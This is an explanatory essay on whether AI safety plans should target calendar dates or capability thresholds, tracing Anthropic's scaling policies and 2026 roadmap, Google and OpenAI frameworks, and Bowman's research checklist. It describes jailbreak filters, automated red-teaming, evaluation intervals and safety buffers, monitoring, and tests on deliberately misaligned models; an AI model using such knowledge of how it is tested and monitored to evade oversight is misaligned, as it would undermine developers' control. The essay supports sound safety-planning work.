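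Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test, so they should focus on the earlier date. Funders probably don't pass it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organizations have time to form. For work on other problems, such as preventing people from using AI to stage a coup, Forethought favors focusing on timelines of more than ten years. Such work is only useful if AI doesn't take over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

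These estimates of how good the future would be are largely guesses. Even if they are right, a difference of 30–50% is small next to the tenfold difference in effort that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected. The comparison between dates therefore depends more on how much work other people will do in each case, and on whether a particular person can do anything useful in a year. Forethought also leaves out how likely each date is, so a planner has to multiply the leverage for each date by her own probability for that date.

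In the earlier invented forecast, the ability had a 25% chance of arriving within four years and a 75% chance of arriving later. If the planner's work would do three times as much good in the cases where the ability arrives within four years, she can give those cases three times the weight. The early and late cases then count equally, and her one-in-four deadline moves from year 4 to a few months after the end of year 2. Giving early arrival extra weight therefore moves the deadline earlier, just as a lower tolerance for being late would.

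A large organization can set different planning horizons for different groups. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs focus on very short timelines, while high-school students focus on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. A funder could likewise give a security team a two-year deadline and a graduate training program a ten-year one. The same forecast would justify both deadlines because the two groups can do different things with the time.

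### Plans that suit any date

Some people try to make their plans depend less on the forecast. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends research that humans have no hope of finishing in time. He expects that AI will do much of the alignment research once it is good enough, and that somebody will have to point it at promising directions. A half-finished line of research gives the AI something to continue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study.

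On this view, a team working on a twenty-year problem still has a deadline, but for describing the problem rather than solving it. Before AI can take over the research, the team needs to set out clearly what the problem is, what people have tried and what a good answer would look like. This helps only if there is a period when AI can do the research and people can still direct and check it, which Leike's schedule also depended on. If that period lasts weeks, the AI may not finish the work.

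Some campaigners for a pause on frontier AI development prefer actions that make sense on any timeline. They argue that a halt until developers can proceed safely would help whether the danger is two years away or ten, so nobody needs to rewrite the case for it when a new model comes out. They also point out that people abandon projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and often end up with something worse.

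Forecasts are still useful to such a campaign. Officials who doubt that advanced AI is close may want evidence before they act, and a law imposing a pause takes months or years to pass and enforce. So even if a pause is a good aim on every timeline, the campaign could succeed too late on the short ones.

Google DeepMind has tried to shorten the lead times instead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were very unsure when powerful AI would arrive but thought 2030 plausible. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, with safeguards the company could put in place quickly if it had to, so they favored measures that fit easily into how developers already train and run models. Examples include better training against harmful requests and monitoring of what a model does. They recognized that other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees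 but doubted that these would be ready in time.

When safeguards can be applied this quickly, it hardly matters whether a planner's forecast for 2030 is right. For misuse, such as help with weapons, Shah and colleagues still proposed forecasting when a model would reach each capability threshold and preparing safeguards accordingly.

Their approach relies on AI improving without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research put into it. Progress could be very fast in calendar time, as long as each generation of models gave some warning of the next. They also limited the plan to AI about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left new risks from superintelligence for later. OpenAI's Superalignment team had instead focused on superintelligence.

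A company can shorten lead times more easily for software than for the strictest protection against theft. It still has to start work on that protection years ahead, based on a forecast.

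## The case for capability levels

A company that sets capability-based milestones has to track its models' capabilities rather than dates, so its goals don't depend on an accurate forecast. In September 2023, Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around this idea, and other developers followed. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy METR studied for the original 2024 version of that report used capability thresholds.

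### Why ability matters more than the year

A model that can teach a novice to make a biological weapon is dangerous whenever it arrives. A date such as July 2027 is only a proxy for that moment, and it becomes a poor one when the forecast behind it changes. In the earlier example of a four-year plan, one surprising model doubled the chance of finishing late. A planner who had written "before any model can do this" could have kept her goal, although she would still have had to hurry.

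The year matters a little, because defenses improve and dangerous information spreads. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by measuring a model's risk against what people could do without advanced AI. If countries became better at stopping biological attacks, a model that once needed strict safeguards might need fewer. In 2024, Anthropic added a fixed baseline for measuring danger from weapons, which was what an attacker could have done with the online resources available in 2023.

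Tying safeguards to capability also keeps a company from building them too early. Anthropic expected that protecting its model weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies would take 5–10% of its employees. A company that assigned that many people five years before it had a model worth stealing would waste a great deal of work. It would also be guessing at which safeguards to build. Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it" because nobody in 2023 could specify good safeguards for models far beyond those that existed.

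People can also agree on a threshold without agreeing on a timeline. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, and four more have joined since. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, proposed a demanding standard for such policies in his 2024 checklist of what AI safety work has to achieve. He called it the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic about such risks. A policy passes if another developer could adopt it, put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense, and would still behave safely or at least fail in a way that everyone can see.

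A calendar deadline for aligning superintelligence would do badly on this test. The skeptic would see no reason to start, and nothing would happen to the company's products if he didn't. Under a capability-based policy, he has to run the tests and act on the results. This works only if the policy leaves him little room to interpret the results. Bowman found it hard to see how Anthropic's policy could pass unless trusted outside organizations judged whether the company had met it.

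A threshold can also give a company a commercial reason to finish its safety work. If the company keeps its commitment, its next model has to wait for the safeguard, so the people who want to sell the model also want the safeguard finished. No product depended on the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so the team's requests for chips were easier to refuse.

### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Each ASL matches a set of safeguards to a degree of model capability, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. The 2023 version covered catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

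| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be much use to an attacker | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own | Security that criminals are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense, and safeguards that expert testers fail to get around |
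| ASL-4 | Left for Anthropic to define before it trained an ASL-3 model | Also left for later |

For each capability level, Anthropic had to have protection against theft ready before it trained a model at that level or continued training one that had reached it, because someone could steal the weights even if the company never released the model. It had to have safeguards against misuse ready before anyone used the model, including its own staff.

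In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated *Capability Thresholds*, the model abilities that trigger stronger protection, from *Required Safeguards*, the protections themselves. This let Anthropic strengthen only the protections needed for a particular danger. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a weapon of mass destruction required ASL-3 protection against both theft and misuse. A model that could automate AI research required at least the ASL-3 protection against theft.

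Anthropic said a model would reach the AI research threshold by fully automating the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. "Dramatically" meant that the world's best model would improve as much in one year as models had in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic also set an easier checkpoint, a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It aimed to have the ASL-3 protection against theft finished, or nearly finished, by then. This gave the security team an earlier deadline that was still based on capability.

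### When to test

Anthropic's policy depended on testing models often enough to notice when one was approaching a threshold. The 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and a new algorithm makes each unit twice as effective, effective compute grows fourfold.

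Tests scheduled by growth in effective compute adjust to the pace of progress. A fourfold increase takes about seven months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about five months if it grows thirtyfold. A company that stopped training bigger or better models would never trigger this rule.

Anthropic's capability-based policy still relied on the calendar for some tests. Developers can make an existing model more capable by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or prompting it more cleverly, so Anthropic also promised tests every three months. It explained in 2024 that it counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them.

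The three-month interval was too short because Anthropic's teams spent so much time running tests that they had too little left to improve them. Anthropic also reported finishing its latest round three days late. The 2024 policy extended the interval to six months and kept the fourfold rule. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the best, uses the same two intervals.

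### The safety buffer

A model can become dangerous between tests. Anthropic dealt with this by adding a *safety buffer*, a gap between the capability level that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous. In 2023, it aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous as to trigger the warning.

The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the warning threshold is 1 unit of effective compute and the danger level is 6. A model tested at 0.99 units passes, and its next test comes at just under 4 units. By then it is well past the warning threshold, but it still needs about 50% more effective compute to reach the danger level. If the buffer were only threefold, the model would already have passed the danger level.

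A fixed buffer gives a company less time when progress is faster. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a buffer of size *B* lasts

12 × log *B* / log *g* months.

Anthropic's 2024 policy estimates *g*. It puts yearly growth at 4.2 times from computing power for training the leading models, 2.8 times from better algorithms, and roughly 3 times from improvements after training. The first two factors multiply to about 12, and all three to about 35. The first two rows of the table use round numbers close to these. The last row uses roughly the growth that Anthropic counted as dramatic acceleration, since 35 × 35 is a little over 1,000.

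| Growth in effective compute per year | How long a sixfold buffer lasts | Time between tests at every fourfold increase | Shortest warning before the danger begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.3 months | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 30 times | 6.3 months | 4.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 0.7 months |

The last column shows the shortest warning, which occurs when a model falls just short of setting off the alarm at one test and sets it off at the next. Testing every three months as well would raise this warning to 6.3 months in the first row and 3.3 in the second. It wouldn't help in the third, where the fourfold increases already come more often than every three months. In 2024, Anthropic wanted to finish each full round of tests, including the decision that followed, within about a month. At thirtyfold growth, that would use up most of the 1.4-month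 warning.

These figures assume smooth growth, whereas real models arrive in jumps, but they still show which safeguards a team can wait to build until the alarm goes off. The six-week filter from the earlier example would usually fit within a sixfold buffer, though not always in the worst case. A secure facility takes two years, so waiting for the alarm to start one would require a 100-fold buffer at tenfold annual growth and a 900-fold buffer at thirtyfold, plus more to cover the interval between tests. An alarm set that low would go off for models that were far from dangerous, and managers would soon learn to ignore it.

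Faster progress in AI may shorten lead times for software, since models can write much of it, but it will probably help less with buildings, vetting and chips. If this slower work isn't finished when a model reaches the capability level that requires it, the company has to rely on its promise to pause.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024. When it reviewed the first year, it found that the tests in one area were not designed to establish such a buffer, and it concluded that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. Under the new policy, it would instead make informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests. This better reflected what the testers knew, but a method meant to avoid forecasts now relied on them to decide when a model was too close to a capability level. These forecasts should be much easier to get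 right than a forecast of AGI, because they cover only a few months and a company's own models.

### Google's and OpenAI's versions

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the main thresholds are *Critical Capability Levels*, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The April 2026 version added lower *Tracked Capability Levels* for significant but less severe risks. Google tests each new frontier model before its first outside release. It tests again when a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable, rather than after a fixed number of months or amount of compute.

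For each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold low enough to warn it if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the buffer is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert. This deals directly with the shrinking buffer but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because it had promised a specific interval, whereas Google judges for itself what is "adequate". Google may also choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, which suits a fast-changing field but leaves little time to build any that take long.

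OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with *High* capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with *Critical* capability could create unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework doesn't describe the tests in detail.

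In September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models had reached a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting its safety framework by then. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Every such run would require this documentation, so the developer wouldn't first have to detect that a model had crossed a threshold.

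### A research plan arranged by capability

The company policies mostly concern safeguards for particular models, while Bowman's checklist applies the same approach to a whole program of safety research. The checklist was his own view and did not commit Anthropic to anything, though he drew on many discussions inside the company. He divided the work into three chapters according to what the developer's best models could do. The dividing line is *transformative AI*, which he defined roughly as AI that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research.

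| Chapter | The developer's best models | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative | Make early transformative AI safe enough to use, protect it from theft, and prepare the evidence that it is safe |
| 2. Making the AI systems do our homework | Starting to be transformative, but not dramatically superhuman | Use AI researchers to work out how to align much more capable systems, and reach the strictest level of security |
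| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | None on the list, because the central problems have to be solved by now |

Most of the goals are in the first chapter. Bowman wanted an alignment method good enough for AI that could do large parts of a research job. The method didn't have to be perfect, because people would not yet trust such systems with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behavior before it became a catastrophe. He also wanted safeguards outside the model, such as automated monitoring, that would prevent serious harm even if the model was trying to cause it. Researchers would test these safeguards by building small misaligned systems and letting them try to get past.

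The first chapter also sets goals for showing that a system is safe. Bowman expected that nobody could write a complete list of tests for ASL-4 in advance, so the developer would have to make a *safety case*, a report setting out the evidence that a system is safe in given circumstances. He wanted researchers to draft several of these reports early and to choose projects partly by whether the results would fill a gap in one. The chapter's other goals include studying how models work inside, preparing financially for a possible pause, and working out what people might owe to AI systems if those systems have interests of their own.

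Bowman set a rule that the tests for ASL-4 have to be ready by the time a developer reaches ASL-3, and the tests for ASL-5 by the time it reaches ASL-4. He wrote that the tests will seem premature, but that a good test takes many attempts to develop. The rule guarantees a head start of one capability level without fixing how many months that is. Testers would have three years to prepare the ASL-5 tests if the developer took three years to move from ASL-3 to ASL-4, but only six months if it moved that quickly, and then the buffer problem would return on a larger scale.

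Bowman recognized this problem and expected buffers to become "unsustainable" in the second chapter, when AI would be speeding up AI research. Developers would then need to assess every significant advance, including ones that other companies published or that users stumbled on, so testing would have to be fast and largely automatic. He also warned that the second chapter might end abruptly and that developers would need to be more prepared for the third than they might think.

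Bowman's second chapter resembles the last part of Leike's plan for OpenAI because in both, AI does much of the research needed to align its successors. Leike gave that stage about a year. Bowman gave it no length, so a research manager can't tell from his list whether her team is behind until the next chapter begins. Bowman also thought the start of the second chapter would probably be gradual and hard to pin down.

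The checklist still depends on forecasts. One of Bowman's goals for the first chapter is to predict which dangers will emerge and when, and which safeguards can be ready by then. He assumed that transformative AI, if possible, would probably arrive this decade. His first goal is to keep Anthropic near the frontier, because he thought its safety researchers needed access to the best models. A company that stays near the frontier also helps bring the second chapter closer, so it has some control over how long its first chapter lasts.

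Bowman himself pointed out a weakness in the structure, which depends on risk and capability rising together fairly predictably, so that the first transformative models call for ASL-4 safeguards and the first substantially superhuman ones for ASL-5. But a model might, for example, become extremely good at finding software flaws while still being a poor replacement for most office workers. A developer that waited for the second chapter would then be late with its defenses against cyberattacks. For this reason, Bowman took his list of goals more seriously than the chapters he had sorted them into.

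### The objection that strong security comes too late

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in the first comment on Bowman's post that the strictest protection against theft, one of the most important goals, had to be ready one stage earlier than Bowman proposed.

Bowman wanted ASL-4 security in place for early transformative AI. That security would stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Protection against those attacks was part of ASL-5, which he listed as work for the second chapter. But by his own definition, transformative AI can do AI research, and Greenblatt expected such systems to speed up that research dramatically well before any model was broadly superhuman. Greenblatt wrote that once AI could make the research more than five times as productive, the AI's weights had to be safe from a state that made stealing them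 a top priority. That level of protection corresponds to SL5, the security level with the shielded rooms and specially designed chips, which is separate from Anthropic's ASL-5.

Bowman expected the weights at this stage to be among the most sought-after resources in history. Greenblatt objected that, if so, a developer that spent the second chapter building its strongest defenses would be exposed until they were finished.

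Bowman favored waiting because he thought ASL-4 was about as much security as a developer could adopt without heavily disrupting its research and products. Greenblatt agreed that stronger security would be a large burden, especially if a company had to introduce it in a hurry, but he expected national security to matter more than sales by that point. The long lead times support Greenblatt's view. If the strictest protection takes years to build and the second chapter lasts only one year, a developer that starts when the chapter begins won't finish in time.

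Later policies moved toward his position. METR's template requires protection against top-priority state attacks before a company develops a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) raised the minimum security from ASL-3 to ASL-4 for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress. ASL-4 would protect against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need even stronger security. ASL-3 remained enough for a model that could only replace an entry-level researcher.

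If a developer ties a safeguard to the wrong capability level, slower progress won't correct the mistake. Suppose a team plans to have SL5 protection one stage after AI research is automated. The protection will be one stage too late whether automation happens in 2032 or 2045, while a plan to have it by 2029 would be in time for either date.

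## The case for mixing the two

Anthropic had built its safety policy around capability levels since 2023. On 24 February 2026, it rewrote that policy and published the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals with target dates. The policy still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises to meet them alone, or to pause if it can't. The company's own plans are in the roadmap.

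Anthropic thought the old policy had worked for ASL-3. The company had put those protections in place at a reasonable cost, and competitors had adopted similar policies. It expected trouble at the higher levels because its testers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the safeguards might be more than one company could build. It cited a report by RAND, the research institute that devised the SL5 security level. The report found that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

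These reasons explain why Anthropic gave up some capability-based promises, but not why it adopted calendar deadlines. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller explanation on the same day.

### Which goals got work done

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change a month later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks for himself rather than the company, he says the first purpose of these policies was to act as a forcing function. A company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will be embarrassed not to have it, so its staff will work hard to build it. This works mainly because everyone in the company knows that the leadership supports the goal, and anyone who endangers it meets resistance. The promise doesn't have to be unbreakable.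 Karnofsky judged the old policy by how well it had worked as a forcing function in three cases.

The best case was the ASL-3 protection against misuse. Anthropic needed its models to resist *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse, in this case with chemical or biological weapons. Its researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers. Deploying the filters took at least as much effort as inventing them. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. The policy gave them a shared goal, and it gave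 one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure they met it. Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The ASL-3 protection against theft had mixed results, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought it had to stop technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met this narrower standard without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the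 company excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025. Karnofsky credits the goal with making Anthropic expand its security work faster, but he worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

The ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements failed. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would be capable enough to need protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in two years without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models enough to have a similar effect. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't take effect soon.

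The requirement also put pressure on the people who assessed the models, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would oblige Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own, at great cost. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models fell short of the thresholds and that its safeguards were on track.

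He concluded that a goal drives work best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compared it to a runner who runs a faster 5K when she tries to beat her own record than when she tries to beat the world record. The goal also has to be clearly worth reaching, because a strong incentive to do the wrong thing takes people away from better work. Anthropic had derived the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements from what would make the risk low, without first asking whether it could meet them. If the threshold was two years away and the work would take longer than that, Anthropic would have missed it even by starting immediately.

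### What the three cases support

The filters against misuse came from a capability-based milestone that had no date, so Karnofsky's best example shows that a capability level can drive work when people can see how to build the safeguard. His argument supports setting achievable goals, and dates matter because whether a goal is achievable depends on the time allowed. "Stop state-backed thieves before AI can automate research" may be achievable if automation is ten years away and impossible if it is two years away. A team given that goal can't tell how long it has, but it can judge whether it has enough people to finish a list of security improvements by July 2027.

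The comparison between ASL-3 and ASL-4 is imperfect because the two differed in more than difficulty. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 mostly undefined. In March 2025, it also dropped its commitment to design the tests for each level by the time it reached the one below, reasoning that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Staff may have lacked direction partly because the goal was vague, not only because it was out of reach. Karnofsky himself calls the ASL-4 goals "daunting and abstract". A precise list of ASL-4 security measures might have led staff to do more work, even if the company couldn't have completed them all in time.

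A commenter on Karnofsky's post also disputed the success with ASL-3, estimating that someone could jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours, which would hardly slow down a person serious about building a biological weapon. The commenter admitted to having thought about the subject for only about five hours, so the estimate is weak evidence. The commenter agreed that Anthropic could not have met the ASL-4 security requirement, and recalled telling its employees so, who replied that the company was on track and would pause if necessary. On this account, the failure had less to do with the type of goal than with Anthropic's judgment of what it could do, which should worry anyone relying on the company to choose achievable dates.

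A more basic problem is that an achievable goal may not be enough to keep people safe. Karnofsky's answer depends on his view that ordinary improvements each reduce the risk somewhat. He doesn't believe that disaster is nearly certain unless companies adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on course for. If he is right, the best plan is the one that gets the most useful work done. But if safeguards do little until they are very strong, a company could meet all its dated goals and still be about as dangerous as before. A capability threshold with demanding safeguards attached at least shows how far the company has to go.

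Anthropic could have kept its old requirements and added a dated list, but Karnofsky rejected this because it would have left the company with two incompatible plans. If making the risk very low would take all of a security team's people for several years, the team can't also give priority to what it can finish this year. The company would have had to tell staff to follow the dated list anyway. Anthropic instead used its recommendations for the industry to describe what safety would require at each capability level, and its roadmap to describe what the company expects to do.

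### How the roadmap works

Before putting a goal on the roadmap, Anthropic's staff asked the people who would do the work whether they thought they could do it. They also tried to imagine circumstances in which the company would regret the promise because those people could have reduced risk more by working on something else. The first goals date from 19 February 2026 and cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. For some of them, Anthropic also published how confident it was of success.

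The goals aren't binding. Anthropic can change them, although it has said it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. Version 3.4 of the policy requires it to announce whether it has met each goal and to set new goals when it meets existing ones. It must also discuss changes and missed goals in its *Risk Reports*, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. The public roadmap leaves out some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can read the full version.

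Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to give staff enough reason to meet the dates. He accepts that the prospect of having to stop training new models would be a stronger incentive, and people inside Anthropic have argued about whether the roadmap will work as well without it. He doesn't claim to know whether it will, but he is fairly optimistic because the new goals are more specific and realistic.

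Version 3.4 also ties several of the dated goals to a capability threshold for automated research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as reached if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible main cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security research projects and to have systematic alignment tests, a better method of finding jailbreaks, and Risk Reports that outside experts review. It also plans to be keeping central records of its critical AI development work, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble.

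Anthropic thinks it is "plausible" that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. All but one of the original goals had target dates no later than 1 January 2027. The capability threshold is the reason the work matters, a forecast converts the threshold into a rough date, and each team can plan around that date. However, "plausible" could mean a chance of 5% or 40%, so nobody outside the company can use the forecast to calculate how likely the work is to be late.

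### The record to October 2026

The table shows what became of the original goals and the two projects that grew out of one of them.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects started |
| Write a report on which customer data to keep for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
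| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly met, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Make checks on Claude's alignment more systematic | 1 October 2026 | Mostly met, then retired |
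| Find jailbreaks better than paid outsiders can | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Harden security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due, with two areas added |

The red-teaming goal was the clearest success. *Red-teaming* means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses, and Anthropic wanted to match the outsiders it pays through a bug bounty. In February, it had only moderate confidence that it could do so by January 2027, because the method still needed research. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that had run from 20 April to 11 September 2026. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions about biological weapons with one of three generations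 of filters. Anthropic found that its system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and tied in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

This result came almost three months early, and the goal had a stated test and a measurable outcome. It is good evidence that Anthropic can pick an ambitious, achievable target and hit it, although the company chose the test and judged the result itself. The comparison covered only the filters against biological weapons, while the original goal mentioned chemical weapons too. The early finish doesn't show that the deadline sped up the work, because a research team with a promising method might have worked just as fast without one.

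A dated goal can slip when it competes with more urgent work, as happened in Anthropic's study of extreme security. Anthropic wanted to know what its research would look like on networks cut off from the outside world, and how much this would slow people down. The first phase, an inventory of what the company would need with estimates of cost and time, was due by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on the broad security hardening due in July 2027, which it thought would do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

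Anthropic could have kept its promise to meet the May date by doing less valuable work. Instead it let the date slip by four and a half months and told the public why, which is the flexibility Karnofsky meant. But a company that had fallen behind would also say it had something more important to do, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, and had begun putting the controls into use. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and sounded more hopeful about this than it had in May. It had largely set aside the physical security that the original study was supposed to include.

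Anthropic deliberately left the follow-up to its data report without a date. It keeps no record of some customers' conversations with its models, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. After studying the problem, it started a major project to change how it would keep data for certain future models. It had promised to publish a new goal within six weeks of the report or announce that it wouldn't, and in May it announced that it wouldn't. Anthropic said that other internal processes already gave staff enough reason to finish, so a public date would add little. That makes sense if dates are a tool for getting work done, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the project is late.

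Alignment proved the hardest subject to manage this way. The goal due on 1 October 2026 concerned Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's researchers were to check training data against the constitution, use tools that look inside a model when assessing its alignment, and test those assessments thoroughly on models they had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic had been less sure about the tools than about the rest of the assessments, but the tools became an important part. The tests on misaligned models were less extensive than intended. Anthropic ran the check on training data but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

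On 19 October, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most useful. Its only remaining commitment in this area is to keep the public constitution up to date. Dropping a weak goal is better than pursuing it just because it is on the list, and the company may well set a better one. But for now the roadmap has no dated goal for improving alignment, a problem OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve within four years. Planners can estimate how long it takes to install a security control or build a monitoring system. They know much less about what it would take to make a model's alignment trustworthy, so a rule that favors achievable goals tends to favor work other than alignment.

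Many of the early dates applied to small steps. Anthropic promised to choose projects by April, to write a report, and to decide within a few weeks whether to set another goal. Such promises are easy to keep, which makes the success rate less impressive. They are also a sensible way to set deadlines for uncertain work. A team could say in February when it would know more about SL5-style security, even though nobody could have said how long it would take to make it practical.

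Anthropic added two policy goals to its roadmap on 19 October. By 15 December 2026, it plans to propose how governments could support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish options for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided not to. It had made no further changes by 24 November.

### A security date after the forecast

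Anthropic's main security goal is due in July 2027, several months after the earliest point at which the company thinks automated research could arrive. This is consistent with the roadmap, which calls only for "most" goals to be complete when automated research arrives. But neither the roadmap nor the policy lists the broad hardening among the goals Anthropic expects to finish by that point. The only security item that both include is the set of ambitious research projects, and a prototype of a secure environment doesn't protect the systems that hold the real models.

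In May, Anthropic moved staff to the hardening work and expected them to make significant progress within months. In October, without changing the date, it expanded the goal to include the physical security of data centers and the security of computing platforms, which both matter more as it builds its own facilities. It will meet the goal if it completes a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, so some known weaknesses may remain in July 2027.

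Meeting the July goal on time also wouldn't give Anthropic the security it recommends for the industry. For models that can automate research, it recommends protection roughly equal to SL4, one level below SL5, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic doesn't present the July goal as reaching that level.

The date is late because Anthropic based its goals on when the team could finish the work rather than on when the danger might begin. Publishing the forecast beside the goals at least shows the gap between them. To close it, the company would have to do the work faster, do less of it, or delay the model.

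There were signs in the summer of 2026 that the gap might matter. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models could not yet replace its research staff. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's best internal model could diagnose 62.8% of a set of problems that its researchers had once solved, up from 54.8% for an earlier model. Anthropic thought a model that could fully substitute for those researchers would score about 85%. Nobody knows how soon a model will reach that score, and the test covers only part of a researcher's job.

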